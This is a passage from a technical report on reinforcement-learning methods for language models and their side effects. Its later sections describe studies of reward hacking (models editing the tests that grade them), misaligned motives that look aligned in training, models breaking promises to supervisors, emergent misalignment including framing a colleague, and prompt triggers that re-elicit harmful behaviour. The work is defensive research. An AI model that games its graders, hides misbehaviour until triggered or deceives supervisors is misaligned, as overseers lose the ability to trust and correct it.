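| 0.6 | +0.075 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.2 |

Takashiro and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with k = 2. MaxPO's average pass@256 on five benchmarks was 5.2% higher than PKPO's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By the end of training, an estimate of gradient noise was 77.4% lower for Llama. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts per problem, as expected for a method that optimizes single attempts.

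The choice between max@k estimators often matters less than it seems, because some are closely related. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) optimizes max@k by transforming each rollout's reward, and extends the method to off-policy samples. Takashiro and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's mean from these transformed rewards gives the MaxPO advantage times a constant. Their language-model experiments used only math problems with checkable answers, so they did not test noisy or partial rewards. Max@k also provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, so it is most promising where a score separates better failures from worse ones.

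### Training on a single open problem

A developer who wants only one solution to one problem can train the model on that problem while it searches. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) call their version of this TTT-Discover in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best known one, and do not care whether the trained model is good at anything else.

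Each run takes 50 training steps. At each step, the method picks eight earlier solutions as starting points, samples 64 attempts from each, scores all 512 and updates the model. It picks the starting points with the highest values of

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best reward that any attempt starting from that solution has reached, and P is larger for solutions that rank higher. T is the total number of expansions so far, n is the number of times the search has expanded this solution or its descendants, and c sets the weight on exploration. A promising solution therefore loses priority as the search keeps returning to it.

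The training objective is the logarithm of the average of exp(βr), where r is the reward. Leaving aside a KL penalty, a rollout's advantage is

exp(βr) / (average of exp(βr)) − 1

For the four rollouts in the table above and a β of 10, this gives +2.79 to the best rollout, −0.81 to the one with a reward of 0.6 and −0.99 to the others. As β grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward. No fixed β worked well across tasks. Late in a search, improvements can be tiny. Two of the bounds in the next table differ by only about 0.0002 in reward, so a β of 10 would weight them almost equally. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting point.

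Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They compared it with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, which is as many as TTT-Discover makes in 50 steps. The first three problems require mathematical constructions that prove a bound, and the last two require fast programs for graphics processors.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
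|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100, microseconds | 1,371 | n/a | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode on an MI300X, microseconds | 1,654 | n/a | 2,286 | 1,669 |

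TTT-Discover set records on three of these five problems. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve's bound, so a strong model and a checker were enough for a discovery. On TriMul, the same number of independent attempts produced a program almost four times slower than the best human one. TTT-Discover's advantage over independent attempts comes from both training and reusing earlier solutions, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

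Yuksekgonul and colleagues name three concurrent methods that also train during the search: EvoTune, MiGrATe and ThetaEvolve. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, and ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681. ThetaEvolve improved to 1.50314 when it started from AlphaEvolve's construction.

A result can set a record without using a new idea. The TriMul competition's organizers judged that the winning program used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. They also warned that its use of low-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause instability in full workloads. The Erdős construction looks more original because it is an asymmetric function with 600 pieces, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95.

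### What OpenAI has disclosed about its mathematics results

By late 2026, models were finding new mathematics on a much larger scale. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean would catch an error like this, but OpenAI had supplied Lean versions of only some of the proofs.

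Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, which puts the share with results, including partial progress, at roughly 9%. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About two months earlier, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That figure covers the ten solutions and doesn't show how often the model failed.

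This search is very different from TTT-Discover's, which used 25,600 rollouts per problem. But a single agent may try and discard many ideas in three hours, so the number of prompts behind a paper is not the number of ideas the model tried. The announcement does not describe how OpenAI trained the model, so the results show that models can find new mathematics but are not evidence for max@k, exploration bonuses or any other training signal.

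Missing information about training also makes it harder to tell what was new to the model. In September, the same model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result with a Lean proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's paper, quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. This is not evidence that the model copied anything, and the proof is correct either way, but we can't tell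 from the proof's correctness whether its central idea came from the model or from its training data.

### Learning taste from citations

For most research ideas, no program can compute a score. A developer can ask experts to judge the ideas, but experts are slow and expensive. A developer can instead train a model to predict which ideas other researchers will value.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers posted through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations. The judge read only their titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. GRPO training gave it a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

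The table gives accuracy in percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A prediction counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both presentation orders, so a judge that always picks the paper shown first scores 0.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
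| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The judge slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the first test. Its gains held up when the test matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so it had not just learned to recognize famous laboratories or popular subjects. A version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics.

This is good evidence that a model can predict how researchers will receive a paper, but weaker evidence that it can predict lasting value. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important work is slow to attract them. The papers in each pair also differ clearly in citations, while a researcher usually has to choose between ideas that look equally promising. Finally, the training data includes only work that someone finished and posted, so it leaves out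 ideas that failed before anyone wrote them up.

### When a model trains against the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to compute rewards. The model being trained read a highly cited paper's title and abstract and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of these ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight, an idea that beats six of the other seven gets a reward of 6/7, or about 0.86.

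Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in such a group is always 0.5. Comparing ideas makes zero-variance groups rare, but even eight worthless ideas produce a winner, and training reinforces it. Because the average never changes, it can't show whether the ideas are improving, so the developer needs to compare them with a fixed model's ideas.

In such a comparison, three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the ideas were based on papers published after the training period. However, a model trained with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as its judge won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Training the judge on citations had raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3%, but most of the idea generator's gain appeared without that training. Some of the gain may come from better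 ideas, and some from learning to write proposals that language models tend to like. The evaluation can't separate the two, because its evaluators were also language models and nobody carried out the ideas.

A model could score well with such a judge by choosing a fashionable topic, promising large effects or writing a more confident abstract. In real papers, a strong abstract is usually backed by results. A model can promise the same results in a proposal without having them, so training can weaken the relationship between wording and value that the judge learned. Tong and colleagues cite human evaluations in which language models produced novel ideas but often failed to distinguish promising ones from superficially new ones.

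Optimizing the best of several attempts makes this worse. Suppose the variable policy's occasional scores of 0.9 are mistakes by the judge, and all its ideas are really worth 0.3. Ordinary RL would still favor the steady policy, which scores 0.6. Training for max@20 would favor the variable policy, whose apparent score is 0.83, and the developer would end up with an idea worth 0.3 instead of 0.6. Max@k rewards variance in the scores whether it comes from the ideas or from the judge's errors, so it is much safer with a reliable checker than with a learned judge.

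A developer without a checker could use the judge to choose a few ideas to test by experiment. The sample should include some ideas the judge ranked low, so that the developer can find good ideas it misses. Repeating this with ideas from before and after training would show whether the judge's ranking still predicts what works. If it doesn't, the developer can add the new results, including the failures, to the judge's training data before training the idea generator further. This procedure is untested, and it is slow when experiments take months.

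## What else the training may teach, and how to check

Every method in this report can teach the model something its developer didn't ask for, even when the target behavior becomes common and the reward rises as planned. For example, an idea generator may learn to write confident abstracts. Some of these side effects don't show up in training, so the developer has to look for them elsewhere.

### The same behavior for different reasons

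A reward usually depends on what the model writes, not on its motive for writing it. "Motive" here means whatever internal pattern produces the behavior, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings. For example, a model that corrects users' mistakes may be responding to the mistakes, or it may have learned that graders like corrections.

Geodesic simulates a model with three such patterns. One mostly fails the task, an aligned one completes it everywhere, and a misaligned one completes it in training but mostly fails in new settings. The aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same training reward, so the earlier result for two equally good responses applies to them. With the starting shares from that example, 10% aligned and 1% misaligned, training ends at about 89% and 1.1%, and swapping the starting shares swaps the final ones. Both runs have the same learning curve and reach about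 90% success in training. If we assume for simplicity that each pattern always succeeds or always fails, the first run succeeds about 89% of the time in new settings and the second about 1%. In Geodesic's own simulation, three runs with different starting mixtures were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that started with more of the aligned pattern did well in new settings.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that behaves this way by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters. Each character answers questions under one label, A or B, and refuses the same questions under the other. RL on questions labeled A raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy under label B from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. Because they put the two characters into the model on purpose, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible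 but not how often it would arise by itself.

Geodesic also mentions some reason for optimism. A model with a misaligned motive has to behave perfectly in training to earn the full reward. If it sometimes slips, RL will eventually favor the aligned motive, but this can be very slow. If the slips reduce the reward by 1%, raising the aligned motive from 10% to 50% takes about 660 units of time in the two-response model, compared with 6.6 when the misaligned motive earns no reward.

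Another response is to shape which motives a model tries during RL, much as an exploration bonus shapes which answers it tries. Developers could do this through the prompts used for sampling or through earlier training on demonstrations that include reasons. The main argument for this approach is that many motives lead to the same well-rewarded action. Steering between them does not reduce reward, so training creates less pressure to get around the intervention than if the developer blocked a rewarded action.

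This argument assumes that the reward doesn't favor a bad motive. If it does, for example because the grader is easy to fool, training will push against the steering and may well overcome it. Scoring the model's written reasoning for good motives is also risky, since the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what drives its actions. There is little direct evidence so far, because existing experiments don't separate the effect of changing motives from the effect of changing actions.

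It is possible to test for one important motive, which is doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

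grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A single copy wouldn't be enough, because the documents might simply have made the style more familiar.

The gap tended to grow over an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed small. The motive also affected honesty in a test where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Late in the run, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed graders reward than it had early on. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack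 rewards, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but they warn that models can be suspicious of such claims.

### Exploration also finds reward hacks

Anything that helps a model find rare successes can also help it find rare ways to cheat. Geodesic simulates this with an honest approach that gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a hack that always gets a reward of 1. The policy learns the hack if the two start out equally likely, but it learns the honest approach first if the hack starts out much rarer.

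Under the exact gradient, however, the hack always replaces the honest approach eventually. Once nearly all responses are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the hack still has an advantage of 0.2. It then grows as in the earlier two-response example, but at a fifth of the speed. Starting at 1% of responses, it takes about 270 units of time to reach half, and starting at 0.1%, about 2,530. A low starting probability therefore only delays the hack. Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. Some simulated runs started from mixtures that looked safe under the exact gradient but learned the hack anyway because they happened to sample it early. A real run is finite, so a hack that is rare enough may never appear in it.

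In this example, the hack's entire advantage comes from the 20% of tasks that the model can't solve honestly, and exploration methods concentrate on those tasks. Giving rare successes extra weight would then strengthen a hack as much as an honest solution. The developer should check the tests most carefully on tasks with very low success rates, and read the first few successes before training reinforces them.

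In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how much the starting model matters. They turned the Countdown number puzzle into a coding task in which the model can edit both its solution and the program that tests it. Of eight models trained directly with RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini before RL. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated over 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

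They also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. A smaller share only delayed this, as in Geodesic's model. In two Qwen models, a 5% share led to a lower final rate than 10% or 20%, at least within the length of the runs. Anyone who collects demonstrations by keeping whatever passes the grader faces this risk, because a successful hack passes too.

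Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as cheating on a task, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. The model became more likely to misbehave in other tests, such as one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role, but only in the runs where it learned to cheat.

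The best response is to fix the tests, but some flaws will probably remain. Countdown-Code separately checks whether the model solved the original puzzle and never uses the result in the training reward. A developer can similarly grade a sample of rollouts with a stricter or more resource-intensive check that is kept out of training. If the training reward rises while the score on that check stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting a flaw.

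### Inoculation prompting and recontextualization

Sometimes a developer needs training text despite knowing that it teaches something unwanted. For example, many of the available demonstrations of disagreement may also be rude. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt such as "You are rude to users" during training, so that the model doesn't learn to be rude without it, and leaves the prompt out in use. This is the reverse of context distillation, which removes an instruction during training so that the model absorbs the behavior.

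This can work because the added prompt reduces how much training has to change the model. If rudeness starts at 0.1%, training must raise its logit by 11.5 to make it 99% likely on the training prompts. If the added prompt already makes rudeness 90% likely, training only has to raise the logit by 2.4. Even if the whole increase carried over to conversations without the prompt, rudeness there would rise from 0.1% to only 1.1%.

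Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the effect in terms of reward. A single reward often reinforces several traits at once, and if the prompt "explains away" one of them, the update teaches less of it. They added unwanted traits, including overconfidence and avoidance of conflict, to 5% of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Inoculation prompting and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward each substantially reduced how much of these traits the model learned.

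*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes a related method, recontextualization, in which a developer generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains the model on them under prompts that permit it. For example, the developer might sample answers with "Be polite" and train on them with "It's fine to be rude", so that the model learns to be polite even when it's allowed to be rude. Unlike inoculation, which limits the damage from bad examples, recontextualization requires a model that can already produce good ones.

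Inoculation prompting works well in many fine-tuning experiments, but the evidence from RL is mixed. Jose and Stastny found that a prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable prevented the broader misalignment, although the model still learned to cheat. They cite another group's replication that found no measurable benefit, and Africa and Holmes cite work that found only partial protection. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

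Giving the model the same message earlier in training seems to be much less effective. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Similar documents did link reward hacking to particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, which would make it harder to fix a model's motives in advance.

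O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a token and trained a model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only where that token appears. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token in its prompt. Without the token, the model gave such advice about 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. It also kept harmless traits from the same data as the dangerous advice, such as answering in German. Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better overall.

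### When the unwanted behavior comes back

Inoculation prompting makes the unwanted behavior depend on the prompt, and several 2026 papers show that the behavior remains easy to elicit. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

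A user who types such a prompt invites bad behavior, but harmless prompts can have the same kind of effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same malicious prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code responded to that prompt this way.

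Training on the model's own text reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. With that prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, harmless and opposite prompts had no effect. But training Qwen3-32B on its own text didn't reliably help. Including reasoning in the training text also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

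Several groups are trying to remove the trigger. Africa and Holmes use a new token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release, so that no user can type it. After they trained Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports, the English version of the training prompt produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after a version of ordinary inoculation. But the method failed on sycophancy, with Qwen endorsing users' wrong answers 27% of the time, compared with 30% without any inoculation. Africa and Holmes also find that their method hides the behavior instead of deleting it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

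The same problem can affect good behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites the argument that when the training prompt is fixed, what the model learns depends partly on that prompt. If every demonstration of admitting ignorance uses the same system prompt, the model may admit ignorance much less often without it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 64 paraphrases of their inoculation prompt in their comparison runs. Varying the wording is easy enough that developers should probably do it by default.

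### Rare bad behavior also escapes training

The factor p that slows the growth of rare good behavior also slows the removal of rare bad behavior. In the two-response model, suppose the bad response earns 0 and the good one earns 1. Ordinary RL takes about 450 units of time to reduce the bad response from 1% to 0.1%, and about 4,500 more to reach 0.01%. Average reward hardly changes during this time, so it doesn't show that the bad response remains. A language model with many users could still produce the bad response every day.

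Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model to produce responses that the first model might give and that score badly. The second model aims for a distribution in which each response has a probability proportional to

p × exp(−βr)

where p is the first model's probability for the response, r is its reward and β sets how strongly to favor low rewards. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.1% and a reward 5 points below all the others. With a β of 1, it makes up 13% of the target distribution. Because the target also depends on p, the second model looks for bad responses that the first model could plausibly give.

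Each step then combines ordinary RL on the first model's rollouts with a term that directly lowers the log-probability of the bad responses. This term doesn't shrink as the bad response becomes rare. If it has a weight of 0.1 and the second model always finds the bad response, each tenfold reduction in that response's probability takes about 12 units of time.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a single prompt with two-token outputs, where they could compute the probability of a bad output exactly. Ordinary RL reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it with nearly the same average reward. In tests with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, and seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial prompts.

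It is unclear how well RePULSe would work at a larger scale. It needs about twice as much computation per step, and the experiments used short outputs and strong KL penalties. With weaker penalties, it did much worse than ordinary RL that trained for twice as long. It also needs a reward that identifies the bad behavior, so it can't remove a hack that the grader rewards. The second model learns to produce harmful text, so a developer would have to keep it secure. For a model that learned to disagree, RePULSe might help remove occasional insults if the reward model scores them low enough.

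A model could also, in principle, avoid sampling behavior that training would reward, in which case its behavior rate would understate its ability.

### A test plan

The developer should keep a copy of the model from before training and run every test on both versions. Otherwise it's hard to tell what the training caused, because some prompts produce bad behavior in the original model too.

Tests in unfamiliar settings should use whole kinds of tasks that were left out of training, not just individual questions that were. For a model that learned to correct factual claims in chat, the tests could include a wrong figure in a spreadsheet or a false assumption in a request for code. Some tests should repeat the training questions in a different format, since Barzdukas and colleagues' model failed on identical questions under another label. Near copies of the training data are a poor test, as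 the record of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. If the developer later trains on cases the model failed, it should replace those cases in the tests.

For each behavior, the tests should count how often the model fails to show it when it should and how often it shows it when it shouldn't. The average score can rise even if the model has started objecting to true claims or stopped answering.

The developer should also test prompts close to those used in training. If a model learned to disagree under the inoculation prompt "You are rude to users", the set could include:

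1. No system prompt.
2. The exact training prompt.
3. Paraphrases of it.
4. Its opposite, such as "You are never rude to users."
5. Harmless prompts of the same form, such as "You are brief with users."
6. Ordinary prompts that copy the formatting of the training data.

Formatting is easy to overlook when checking what a model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when asked to write its answer as a Python string.

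Comparing the model's internal activations is a more reliable way to choose these prompts than comparing wording alone. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar the activations under each test prompt were to those under the inoculated training prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the prompt brought misaligned answers back, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. When the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer can therefore write several hundred candidate prompts, rank them by activation similarity and test the closest ones thoroughly. The evidence comes from two Qwen2.5 models, so it's sensible to add some prompts at random.

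All of these tests need repeating after any later training, even if that training seems unrelated or was meant to make the model safer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions but remained at 0.41% with the coding format. At that rate, a test with 100 samples would find no misaligned answers about two times in three, so 1,000 or more samples would be better.

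Later training can also fix only the cases it covers. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained their model on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026, each round improved accuracy on the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero. The repeated tests should therefore include settings that no round of training has covered. They should also include the original measurement of the behavior rate, since later training may have made the desired behavior rare again.
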